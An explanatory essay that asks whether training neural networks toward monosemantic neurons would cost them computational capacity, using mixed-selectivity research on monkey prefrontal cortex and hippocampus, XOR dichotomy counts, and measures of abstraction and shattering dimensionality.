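# Would training models toward monosemantic representations cost them computational capacity?

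## What monosemantic neurons are and what "capacity" can mean

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed nonlinear rule. One common rule, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the neuron's activity, and it becomes an input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network's outputs fit the data. Nobody assigns functions to the neurons beforehand, so researchers have to find out what each one responds to after training.

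A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks come close to this, but they seem to be rare in large language models.

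If every neuron were monosemantic, with only one meaning, a person could read the state of a layer as a list of what the model has detected. This would help most where behavioural tests fall short. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that these tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that the ability is absent. Researchers usually train a second model to separate the mixed features of a finished model, but the second model only approximates what the first one computes. A smaller line of research therefore tries to make networks interpretable by design, so that people can understand the model's own parts without a separate model to explain them.

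Whether training models toward monosemantic representations is a good idea depends on whether it reduces their capacity, and researchers disagree about that. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, one group found that performance improves when monosemanticity goes down, while another found that monosemanticity and capacity rise together.

### When a neuron has one meaning

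To call a neuron monosemantic, we need to know how it affects the model's output as well as what activates it. Barez and colleagues say a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue" if its activity is large whenever the model reads the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter changes it. A polysemantic neuron has this kind of causal influence for two distinct concepts.

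Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic still depends on how finely one divides the features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron that responds to praise both in an email and in speech. One can correctly describe it as responding only to praise or as mixing written and spoken praise. A claim that training made some neurons monosemantic therefore always depends on a particular list of features, whether or not that list is stated.

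### Two variables and two neurons

Neuroscientists have their own terms for this. A neuron has pure selectivity if its response depends on only one task variable. It has linear mixed selectivity if its response is a weighted sum of its responses to several variables, and nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response depends on combinations of variables in a way no weighted sum can reproduce. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, argue that a brain of highly specialised neurons could learn only a small number of simple tasks. Four points on a plane can illustrate their reasoning.

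Tye and colleagues use the example of a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on a companion's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. The mouse should eat the fruit if it matches the smell, since the companion evidently survived eating it. Let *a* be 0 for banana breath and 1 for strawberry breath, and let *b* be 0 or 1 in the same way for the fruit the mouse finds. Two pure neurons can code the four resulting conditions, one with activity *a* and the other with activity *b*. Plotted with one axis per neuron, the conditions are the corners of a square.

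A linear readout is a downstream unit that fires when a weighted sum of the neurons, w₁*a* + w₂*b*, is greater than a threshold t. It divides the conditions into those where it fires and those where it doesn't. Each way of dividing the conditions into two groups is called a dichotomy. Four conditions have 2⁴ = 16 dichotomies if we keep track of which group is the firing one.

A linear readout of the two pure neurons can produce 14 of the 16 possible responses to the four conditions. It can fire always or never, which gives two. It can fire for only one kind of breath (strawberry or banana) or only one kind of fruit, which gives four more. The other eight single out one condition, by firing only there or staying silent only there. In the picture, the readout is a straight line across the plane, which can cut off any corner or any side of the square.

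The other two divisions pair opposite corners. One is "exclusive or", usually written XOR, where the readout fires if *a* and *b* differ. The other is its reverse, where it fires if they match, and this is the one the mouse needs. No choice of weights produces XOR, and a few lines of algebra prove it:

- Silence at *a* = 0, *b* = 0 requires t ≥ 0.
- Firing when only one variable is 1 requires w₁ > t and w₂ > t.
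- Silence at *a* = 1, *b* = 1 requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is not negative. This contradicts the last line. Reversing all the signs rules out the matching task as well.

Adding more pure neurons doesn't help. A third neuron with activity 1 − *b* leaves the four points on a plane, and so does a linear mixture such as 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2. But a third neuron with activity *ab*, which is active only when both variables are 1, lifts one corner out of the plane. The points then form a tetrahedron, and a flat surface can separate the corners of a tetrahedron in any way, so all 16 divisions are available. XOR, for example, becomes the weighted sum *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four conditions, so a threshold of one half separates the 1s from the 0s.

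What changed is the dimensionality of the code, the number of independent axes needed to place the activity patterns of all conditions. The square has two dimensions and the tetrahedron three. With more values per variable the gap gets wide. Fusi and colleagues work out the general case for two variables, and if each has ten values there are 100 conditions, which could span 99 dimensions. Pure neurons reach at most 18, however many of them there are. (Both figures leave out the offset from the origin.)

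Losing two divisions out of 16 may sound tolerable. The loss grows very quickly, though, as one adds binary variables with one pure neuron for each:

| Binary variables | Conditions | Possible divisions | Divisions a linear readout can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 |

All this assumes a linear decoder. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an experiment in which two cues jointly determine the direction of a reward by the XOR rule, and notes that a nonlinear decoder could work out the direction from purely selective cells. The pure code therefore contains the information, but a linear decoder cannot extract it. In an artificial network, a later layer can compute the missing product *ab*, but the network then needs extra neurons or an extra layer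 elsewhere.

### One neuron for every combination

Now suppose the same task has four neurons, each responding to only one combination. Their activities are (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), *a*(1 − *b*), (1 − *a*)*b* and *ab*, and on any input exactly one of them equals 1. Each neuron has a single meaning that a person can state, such as "strawberry on the breath, banana on the ground". A linear readout can make all 16 divisions, and its weights are easy to find. Each neuron whose condition should make the readout fire gets a weight of 1, the others get 0, and the threshold is one half.

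A code can therefore be high-dimensional even if its neurons are monosemantic. These four neurons have what neuroscientists call nonlinear mixed selectivity, because each depends on both variables at once. They are also monosemantic in the sense used in interpretability research, provided that a combination of variables counts as a feature. So showing that a network needs nonlinear mixed selectivity does not by itself show that it needs polysemantic neurons.

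A code with one neuron for each combination of n binary variables needs 2ⁿ neurons, which is 1,024 for n = 10 and more than a million for n = 20. Monosemanticity is responsible for only part of this number. A code cannot have more dimensions than it has neurons, so any code that permits every division of 2ⁿ conditions needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 neurons, mixed or not. In the example, mixing saved one neuron, since *a*, *b* and *ab* permitted the same divisions as four neurons with one for each combination.

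The difference matters when neurons are scarce. If the one-per-combination code has only 100 neurons for 1,024 combinations, the other 924 combinations activate no neurons. A readout has to treat those 924 alike, so it can make only 2¹⁰¹ divisions. A hundred diverse mixed neurons can still give every combination its own pattern, which raises the number of divisions to as many as about 2⁴⁷⁰. This is still a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible divisions.

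Most tasks don't need every combination of variables. Tye and colleagues consider two tasks that each use a separate half of 20 variables. Together these tasks take 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons, whereas mixing all 20 variables would take 1,048,576. They also note that a network trained for one task may need only a few specific nonlinear neurons. For the mouse, a single monosemantic neuron meaning "the fruit matches the breath" would be enough. A high-dimensional code is more useful to an animal that has to switch among many tasks, or whose neurons get too little information about which task they serve.

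### Four properties that can come apart

"Monosemantic" often appears alongside "disentangled", "sparse" and "low-dimensional", as if each implied the others. For instance, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) traces monosemantic representations to "disentangled bases, where neurons correspond to isolated features". That is true if the features are whatever the neurons stand for, but not if they are the underlying variables *a* and *b* in the four-neuron code above.

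A disentangled representation gives each underlying variable its own direction in activity space, independent of the others, so that changing *a* moves the activity the same way whatever *b* is. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, distinguish this from an aligned representation, where different groups of neurons encode different variables. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input. (Weight sparsity, where most connections between neurons are exactly zero, is a property of the wiring and need not go with it.) The codes for *a* and *b* combine these properties in several ways:

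| Neurons | Monosemantic | Disentangled | Sparse activity | Dimensions | Divisions, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | yes | yes | no | 2 | 14 |
| (*a* − *b*)/√2, (*a* + *b*)/√2 | no | yes | no | 2 | 14 |
| *a*, *b*, *ab* | if "both" is a feature | no | no | 3 | 16 |
| one per combination | if a combination is a feature | no | yes | 3 | 16 |

The code with one neuron per combination is not disentangled, because changing *a* moves the activity from one neuron to another, and which two neurons are involved depends on *b*.

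Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns the first code in the table into the second. Both neurons now respond to both variables, but the square keeps its shape. A readout that recovered *a* with weights 1 and 0 now recovers it with weights 1/√2 and 1/√2, because (*a* − *b*)/2 + (*a* + *b*)/2 = *a*. For any rotation, rotating the readout's weights along with the activity leaves every weighted sum unchanged, so the readout can make the same 14 divisions and still can't make the other two.

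Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use such a rotation to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In a rotated code, the neurons are thoroughly mixed but the feature directions do not overlap. Training that rotated those directions back onto the neuron axes would make every neuron monosemantic without making a linear readout less accurate. It might even save energy. Tye and colleagues note that pure neurons use less energy than linear mixtures when activity cannot be negative, as in the brain.

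This equivalence is guaranteed only in parts of a network that apply no activation function to each neuron separately. There, one can transform the activity, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with completely different axes. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a single neuron in those parts is interpretable. In a layer with a ReLU, however, moving features onto or off the neuron axes can change what the layer computes. For example, the rotated neuron (*a* − *b*)/√2 is negative when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so a ReLU would set it to zero and change the shape of the code.

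### Four meanings of capacity

"Capacity" is at least as ambiguous. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that discussions of superposition call "capacity". Four broader meanings matter for assessing what a model might lose through monosemantic training.

Storage capacity can be measured in features per dimension, which is the number of feature values a decoder can recover from a layer to a stated accuracy, divided by the layer's width (its number of neurons). If each neuron represents one different feature, the ratio is 1. Superposition can exceed that, but it causes interference, the error from picking up other features whose directions overlap with the one being read. This count, too, depends on the decoder, since a nonlinear decoder can recover features that a linear one cannot.

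Neuroscientists who write about mixed selectivity mostly use "capacity" to mean the number of functions a linear readout can implement, which was 14 or 16 in the example. Fusi and colleagues point out that this number grows exponentially with dimensionality. They also warn that a readout trained on a few noisy examples can do worse in a high-dimensional space than in a well-chosen smaller one.

A third meaning is the range of functions a layer can compute at a given width. Here the layer has to compute new features, such as *ab* from *a* and *b*, rather than only store features computed elsewhere. Computing and storing features can require very different widths. Shi and colleagues review results showing that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

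Engineers usually care about task loss at fixed parameters or compute. Loss is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and compute is the amount of calculation spent on training or running it. This meaning of capacity doesn't require anyone to agree on a list of features first, but it gives the least insight into why a constraint does or doesn't hurt.

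A training method can appear to reduce capacity in one of these senses but not in another. The one-per-combination code lets a linear readout make every possible division of the combinations, but it needs a separate neuron for each one. A network whose task never involves anything like XOR loses nothing when its readout can make only 14 of the 16 divisions. Much also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. *Unboxing the Black Box* cites toy models in which more neurons per layer made the neurons less polysemantic but increased the amount of computation. If someone widens a network until its neurons are monosemantic and its loss matches the original's, the constraint's only drawback is the extra neurons it requires.

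## Mixed neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex

The example of the mouse and the fruit proves that mixing can help a linear readout, but not that any brain relies on it. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is an obvious place to check. Primates depend on it when they follow rules or hold several things in memory, and many of its neurons respond to mixtures of stimuli, rules and movements. Physiologists found such neurons hard to interpret and rarely analysed them. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed them in recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys.

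### A memory task with 24 conditions

The monkeys saw two objects on a screen, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay, they took one of two tests. In the recognition test, a second sequence appeared, and the monkey had to release a bar if it matched the first. In the recall test, three objects appeared together, and the monkey had to look at the two it had seen, in the right order. The tests alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials, so a monkey could know in advance which test was coming.

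Each trial showed one of four objects, then one of the remaining three, and used one of two tests. By the delay after the second object, a trial was therefore in one of 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

One recorded neuron responded when object C came first, and more strongly if a recognition test was coming. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only before a recall test and only if C had come first. This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, and a large proportion of the recorded neurons had it.

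### Measuring dimensionality by counting dichotomies

Dimensionality is hard to measure directly in a brain because neural noise pushes activity patterns off the flat surface they would otherwise lie on, so a low-dimensional code can look high-dimensional. Rigotti's team therefore measured what a linear readout could do with the activity.

The 24 conditions have 2²⁴ (16,777,216) dichotomies. The team trained linear readouts on some of the trials and tested them on held-out trials to estimate N, the number of dichotomies that a readout could implement. They then converted N to a dimensionality with d = log₂ N.

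This convention counts the offset from the origin as a dimension, so the maximum is 24 rather than 23. The conversion is exact at the maximum, because a linear readout can divide 24 points in every possible way only if they span the maximum number of dimensions, but it is an estimate below that. The numbers aren't comparable with the noise-free counts given earlier for two to five binary variables, because a dichotomy counted here only if the readout worked on new, noisy trials.

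The count rose as the readout received more neurons and levelled off near 2²⁴, which means the recorded code reached the full 24 dimensions. When the team ran the same analysis on simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise, they found fewer than 8 dimensions, equivalent to fewer than 256 dichotomies. During the earlier delay, when the monkeys had seen only one object, there were 8 conditions, and the recorded code reached all 8 dimensions.

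One can see why the pure neurons got stuck by counting the free directions that each variable supplies. A neuron that responds only to the first object has four response levels, which can differ from their average in three independent ways. The second object also supplies three directions and the test supplies one. That makes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, or 8 with the offset, however many pure neurons there are. Linear mixtures of the variables stay within the same eight. The other 16 directions all require neurons that respond to combinations:

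| What the activity depends on | Directions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the offset) | 1 |
| First object | 3 |
| Second object | 3 |
| Test | 1 |
| Combination of first and second object | 5 |
| Combination of first object and test | 3 |
| Combination of second object and test | 3 |
| Combination of all three | 5 |
| Total | 24 |

The team had not recorded all the neurons at the same time, so they assembled population patterns from separate recordings. To study populations of more than 237 neurons, they made extra neurons by relabelling the objects. For instance, they treated a neuron's responses to A, B, C and D as responses to B, D, A and C. They checked that the relabelling did not itself add dimensions.

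### Information that averages hide

The mixed responses also contained information that an ordinary analysis of single neurons would miss. Physiologists usually call a neuron selective for the type of test if its average response differs between recognition and recall. That average covers all 12 pairs of objects, so a neuron that fires more before recall for some pairs and more before recognition for others can seem unselective.

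Rigotti's team removed this classical selectivity from every neuron by adding noise that made the two averages equal but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They then tried to decode the type of test from the whole population. In the original data, accuracy peaked close to 100%. After the removal, it began at chance and climbed towards the original level as the trial went on and the monkey had more objects to remember. Accuracy also rose with the number of neurons available to the decoder. The identities of the first and second objects could still be decoded after the same procedure.

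Arithmetic helps explain the slow start. If every neuron has the same average response for both tests, then so does every weighted sum of neurons. A linear readout therefore can't be right in all conditions, because a sum that was above threshold in every recall condition and below it in every recognition condition would have a higher average for recall. It can be right in all but one if the response in that condition is extreme enough to make the averages equal. Before the first object appears, there are only two conditions, one for each test, so making their averages equal leaves nothing to decode. With 24 conditions, a readout could get as many as 23 right.

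### Lower dimensionality on error trials

If the monkeys used the extra dimensions, there should be fewer dimensions on trials where they made mistakes. The monkeys made too few mistakes in the recognition test, so the team looked only at recall, which leaves 12 conditions. The team had enough error trials for 121 neurons to compare them with correct trials.

The dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The number of trials can't explain this, since it differed by less than 4% between the two groups. The team also ruled out changes in average firing rate, in the variability of single neurons and in the share of neurons that were active.

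But the monkeys apparently still remembered the objects. A readout fitted to correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials. The team split each neuron's response into a linear part (the best weighted sum of the separate variables) and a nonlinear remainder. Dimensionality still differed between correct and error trials after they subtracted the linear part, but the difference became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part instead.

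This is a correlation, because nobody weakened the nonlinear part of the code to test whether the monkeys would make more errors. The researchers suggest that influences unrelated to the task may vary more on error trials, and they argue on theoretical grounds that this variation disturbs neurons with strong nonlinear selectivity more than neurons with pure selectivity. A distracted monkey might then show lower dimensionality and make more errors without one causing the other.

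A simulation supports the idea that mixed responses are fragile. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016), a model network received increasingly noisy input. All types of selectivity became rarer, but the more complex types disappeared faster. The model's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity. Noise therefore removes the most useful responses first, a drawback of mixing that the count of dichotomies doesn't capture.

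### What the advantage depends on

The comparison between recorded and pure neurons assumes a linear readout. As in the mouse's task, an extra layer of neurons could have computed the missing combinations. Biological neurons may do some of this in their dendrites, the branches that receive their inputs. Rigotti's team accept that possibility but doubt that all the important nonlinear steps happen inside single neurons, because firing rates could then have stayed low-dimensional.

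The comparison also assumes a fixed set of neurons, but an engineer who wants monosemantic neurons could add neurons for the combinations. Rigotti and colleagues acknowledge that 24 "grandmother cells", one for each condition, would give the same 24 dimensions.

They rule this out for their monkeys with two checks. Such a cell would be active in only one of the 24 conditions, or about 4%, but the recorded activity was rather dense. The sparsest responses also contributed little to the high dimensionality. So these monkeys' neurons were mixed in an untidy way, although the dichotomy count alone does not require such mixing.

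Other brain areas come closer to having a dedicated neuron for each condition. In the navigation experiment mentioned earlier, which used an XOR rule for rewards, some neurons responded on only one type of trial. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that relatively few of these cells were needed to represent the direction of the reward accurately.

### How sparse mixed neurons should be

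Mixed neurons don't require careful wiring. Tye and colleagues trace this idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine in which a middle layer of units received random connections from the input. The random layer was meant to make the patterns separable, and only the readout learned.

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) analyzed a model in which two sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context, feed a layer of neurons through random weights. Each neuron fires if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the coding level, which is the share of neurons active on a given input. For random neurons, this is also the share of inputs that each neuron responds to.

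The coding level affects two things that a readout needs. It has to tell apart inputs that share a component, such as the same stimulus in two contexts (discrimination), and it has to treat noisy versions of one input alike (generalization, in the sense of tolerating noise). For a large layer with random weights, one can calculate how far apart the activity patterns end up in each case. The table gives the share of neurons that differ, relative to two unrelated inputs:

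| | One of two sources differs | Noise flips 5% of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Random layer, half of neurons active | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Random layer, 10% active | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Random layer, 1% active | 0.88 | 0.46 |

In the input, changing one of the two sources moves the pattern exactly half as far as changing both. Pure and linearly mixed neurons have this flat geometry, and a linear readout of them fails at XOR. A code with one neuron for each combination would have a value of 1.00 in the first column, since all its patterns are equally far apart. Sparser activity moves the random layer closer to such a code, so the layer separates combinations better, but it also amplifies noise. If only 1% of a layer of 500 neurons is active, the readout also depends on about five cells and suffers if one of them fails to respond.

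Barak and colleagues found that the best coding level depends on the task but was close to 0.1 in all the realistic situations they analysed. This is sparse, but a neuron with that coding level is far from monosemantic. If there are 1,000 combinations of stimulus and context, it responds to about 100 of them, and because its weights are random, those 100 have nothing in particular in common.

Later models of other brain areas give a similar number for similar tasks. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* (2019) models a part of the hippocampus that keeps growing new neurons. The model's best coding level was 10–15% at first and settled at 4–5% as more neurons were replaced. The fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, has about 2,000 cells of the relevant type. A review, *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024),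 notes that with one cell per odour the fly could encode at most 2,000 odours and would miss an odour whenever the cell for it failed. Some overlap between the cells that respond to different odours also helps the fly treat similar mixtures as similar.

The 10% figure is not a general law, however. In models like these, the readout mostly sorts random patterns into arbitrary groups, and arbitrary groupings favour sparse codes. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023) extends the theory to continuous tasks, such as smooth control of movement, and finds that they need different codes. Sparse layers more easily learn functions that change abruptly from one input to the next, and dense layers those that change slowly. According to the paper, this bias matters more for learning than dimensionality alone. The brain doesn't seem to use a single coding level either.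 Tye and colleagues say that about 10–15% of neurons in the amygdala and 30–40% in the prefrontal cortex respond to a cue that predicts a shock.

### Fewer errors for the same number of spikes

So far the case for mixing has depended on linear readouts. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, give a reason to mix that does not depend on them. They ask how often an ideal decoder misidentifies a stimulus from noisy neurons when all codes have the same energy budget for spikes.

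The stimuli have K features, such as shape and colour, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one particular combination of values of O features, and there is a neuron for every such combination. Order 1 is pure selectivity, with separate neurons for "square" and "red". At order 2, there are neurons for combinations such as "red square". When O = K, each stimulus has its own neuron.

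Three quantities follow from this definition, where C(K, O) is the number of ways to choose O features out of K:

- The code needs C(K, O) × nᴼ neurons.
- On any stimulus C(K, O) of them are active, which Johnston and colleagues use as the energy of the response.
- The two most similar stimuli are at a squared distance of 2 × C(K − 1, O − 1).

Dividing the squared distance by the energy gives 2O/K. At equal energy, the most easily confused stimuli therefore move further apart as the order rises, and noise is less likely to turn one into the other. For noise that is independent in each neuron, the error rate is roughly the number of nearest neighbours times Q(s√(O/2K)), where s is the signal-to-noise ratio and Q gives the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds its argument. With three features of five values each and s = 9, the formulas give:

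| Order | Neurons | Active at once | Squared distance per unit of energy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 15 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 3 | 4/3 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 3 (one neuron per stimulus) | 125 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 80 million |

Mixed codes use fewer spikes for the same reliability, but they need more neurons, as the second column shows, and the gap grows with the number of features. For six features of ten values each, a pure code takes 60 neurons and a fully mixed one takes a million. Neurons use energy even when they are silent. When Johnston and colleagues include this energy, they find that some mixed code still beats the pure one once the total energy budget, in the units of their model, is at least n²K².

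Pure codes do better in some cases. In the fully mixed code, all stimuli are equally far apart, so a decoder that misreads a 90° orientation is as likely to output 180° as 100°. If large mistakes are worse than small ones, pure and lightly mixed codes do better when energy is scarce. Some kinds of noise in the input, before the neurons encode it, also do more damage to more mixed codes.

Johnston and colleagues also tested whether the brain mixes features when a linear readout does not require it. They reanalysed recordings from the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys doing a task with two behaviourally independent features. They found mixed selectivity there too, which fits their view that mixing improves reliability in general.

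The most reliable code in this analysis assigns each neuron a single nameable stimulus, which is somewhat encouraging for interpretability. Johnston and colleagues point out that any rotation of this code is equally reliable, including rotations in which almost every neuron changes its activity for every stimulus. Their result is therefore a strong argument for coding combinations, but it gives little reason to avoid monosemantic neurons, provided there are enough of them.

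### Too many variables to mix

Tye and colleagues observe that laboratory tasks tend to involve very few variables, sometimes only one or two. A few hundred neurons can easily reach the maximum dimensionality in an experiment with 24 conditions, but in real life there would not be enough neurons, since even 20 binary variables produce over a million conditions. Reaching the maximum also requires neurons with diverse responses, because many copies of one nonlinear neuron add only one dimension.

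Tye and colleagues propose that brains get around this by gating, which means selecting the variables that a circuit mixes at a given moment. Suitable connections can do the selecting, and the researchers suggest that two other mechanisms can too: rhythmic activity that groups neurons into temporary ensembles, and chemical signals that make some neurons more responsive than others. They also say that pure selectivity is more common where sensory signals enter the brain and where motor commands leave it. A dedicated pathway has an advantage there because it carries its signal with little interference from others.

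The prefrontal cortex may not keep the extra dimensions in its representation of a task, even a small one. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys, starting from the first session in which the animals met an XOR rule. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and received a reward after blue with square or green with diamond, but not after the other two pairings. Early in training, a linear readout could recover the colour, the shape and their XOR combination from the neurons' activity, as the theory of random mixing predicts.

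Over the following sessions, colour and shape became harder to decode, and so did the width of the shape, which never affected the reward. The XOR combination stayed as easy to decode as before. Wójcik and colleagues also averaged decoding accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting eight conditions into two groups of four, and this average fell. The share of variance along the strongest direction rose from 47% to 58%. The electrodes moved between sessions, so these results describe changes in the population rather than in individual neurons tracked over time.

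Rigotti's monkeys had to switch between two tests and keep track of an ordered pair of objects, so they had more use for combinations than animals with one fixed rule. The newer result suggests that a high-dimensional mixture is most useful before an animal knows which combination matters. Similarly, when Wójcik and colleagues trained artificial feedforward networks on the same task with a penalty on activity, the networks converged on units that responded only to the XOR combination.

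## Codes that are both abstract and high-dimensional

The number of dichotomies a readout can make measures how well a code keeps conditions apart. But an animal also has to treat conditions alike when their differences don't matter. If a monkey learns what a signal means while earning juice, it should still understand the signal when the juice stops. A code that gives every condition an unrelated activity pattern doesn't help, because the pattern for "signal with juice" has nothing in common with the one for "signal without juice".

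High dimensionality could therefore let an animal respond flexibly to familiar conditions but leave it unable to handle new ones. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) worked out when this happens and tested whether it happens in monkeys.

### Four ways to arrange four conditions

Suppose that one of two rules, or contexts, applies on each trial, and that the trial either brings a reward or doesn't. The four resulting conditions are four points in activity space. Now train a linear readout to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials only, and test it on unrewarded trials. Whether it succeeds depends on how the points lie, and Bernardi and colleagues compare four arrangements:

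- If the points lie at random, the readout performs at chance, because the boundary between the two rewarded points has no relation to the position of the unrewarded ones. A readout trained on all four conditions can still make any division.
- If the two points of each context form a tight cluster, the readout generalizes perfectly. But only noise separates the points within a cluster, so context is the only thing anyone can decode.
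- If the points form a square, with context along one side and reward along the other, both variables generalize. This is the disentangled code, and a linear readout of it cannot compute XOR.
- If something pushes the corners of the square off the plane, all divisions become possible. Both variables still generalize as long as the push isn't too large.

Cross-condition generalization is a readout's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, averaged over the possible choices of training conditions. Bernardi and colleagues say that a code represents a variable in an abstract format if this accuracy is significantly higher than it would be for randomly placed points. Ordinary decoding tests hold out some trials from every condition but train on the rest, so a readout can pass them without generalizing in this sense.

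Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear readout across all the ways to split the conditions into two equal groups (balanced dichotomies). Chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. In the study by Wójcik and colleagues, shattering dimensionality fell as the monkeys learned their rule.

The parallelism score can be computed without a readout. An arrow runs from each condition on one side of a dichotomy to a partner on the other side. The score is the average cosine of the angles between these arrows, for the pairing that makes this average highest. It is 1 if the arrows are parallel and close to 0 for random points in a large population. A high score usually predicts good generalization, but generalization can still fail, for instance if the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions.

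A small example shows how the measures trade off. Let one neuron have activity x = ±1 for the context and another y = ±1 for the reward. A third neuron has activity z = cxy, which is +c if the two signs match and −c if they don't. A context readout trained on the rewarded conditions sees the points (1, 1, c) and (−1, 1, −c), and the best boundary between them is x + cz = 0. For the unrewarded conditions, (1, −1, −c) and (−1, −1, c), x + cz equals 1 − c² and −(1 − c²), so the readout classifies both correctly when c is less than 1. The XOR readout needs only z, so it works when c is greater than 0.

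Without noise, then, any c between 0 and 1 allows both perfect generalization and every possible division. With noise, one has to compromise. If each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the readouts learn from noise-free averages, the measures are:

| Strength of the third neuron (c) | Shattering dimensionality | Cross-condition generalization | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|---|
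| 0 (square) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Both measures stay close to their highest values in the middle rows. At c = 0.3, the third neuron contributes only 4% of the variance between conditions, but it makes XOR readable on 84% of trials. Bernardi and colleagues likewise found in simulations that both measures stay high across a surprisingly wide range of distortions.

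At c = 1 the four points are equally far apart, as in the code with one neuron per combination. Such a code is monosemantic and allows every division, but it cannot generalize at all. A readout trained only on rewarded trials never learns weights for the neurons that fire only on unrewarded trials. Using such a code to make a network interpretable would therefore require training examples of every combination.

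But monosemantic neurons don't have to lead to this result. All three neurons in the example are monosemantic if "context and reward match" counts as a feature, and at c = 0.5 they generalize almost perfectly. Rotating the four points would mix the variables in every neuron without changing any number in the table.

### Monkeys and an unannounced change of rule

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys on a serial reversal learning task to see where real neurons fall between these extremes. The monkey held down a button, saw one of four familiar fractal images, and then had to release the button or keep holding it. The correct response earned juice for two of the images, but only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial for the other two.

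After 50 to 70 trials the context changed without warning. The correct action switched for all four images, and two of the images also switched between earning juice and not earning it. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. Three binary variables describe these conditions: context, value (juice or no juice) and action (release or hold). The analysis excluded the tenth of trials in which a coloured frame revealed the context.

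The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong, but they performed above chance on the other three the first time they saw each one in the new context. They had evidently inferred from the changed outcomes that the outcomes for the other images had changed too.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. They examined all 35 balanced dichotomies of the eight conditions. Three of these are context, value and action, and most of the others have no simple description. If the conditions formed a perfect box, with one variable along each edge, a linear readout could separate only seven of the 35 without error: the three variables and four majority votes among them, such as "at least two of context 1, juice and release".

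The analysis covered two 900-millisecond windows, one ending just before neurons could respond to the image and the other starting just after. In the earlier window, value and action refer to the previous trial, since the monkey doesn't know yet which image is coming.

| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Anterior cingulate cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering dimensionality before the image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
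| Abstract variables before the image | context, value | context, value, action | context, value, action |
| Shattering dimensionality after the image | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Abstract variables after the image | context, value, action | value, action | value, action, context very weakly |

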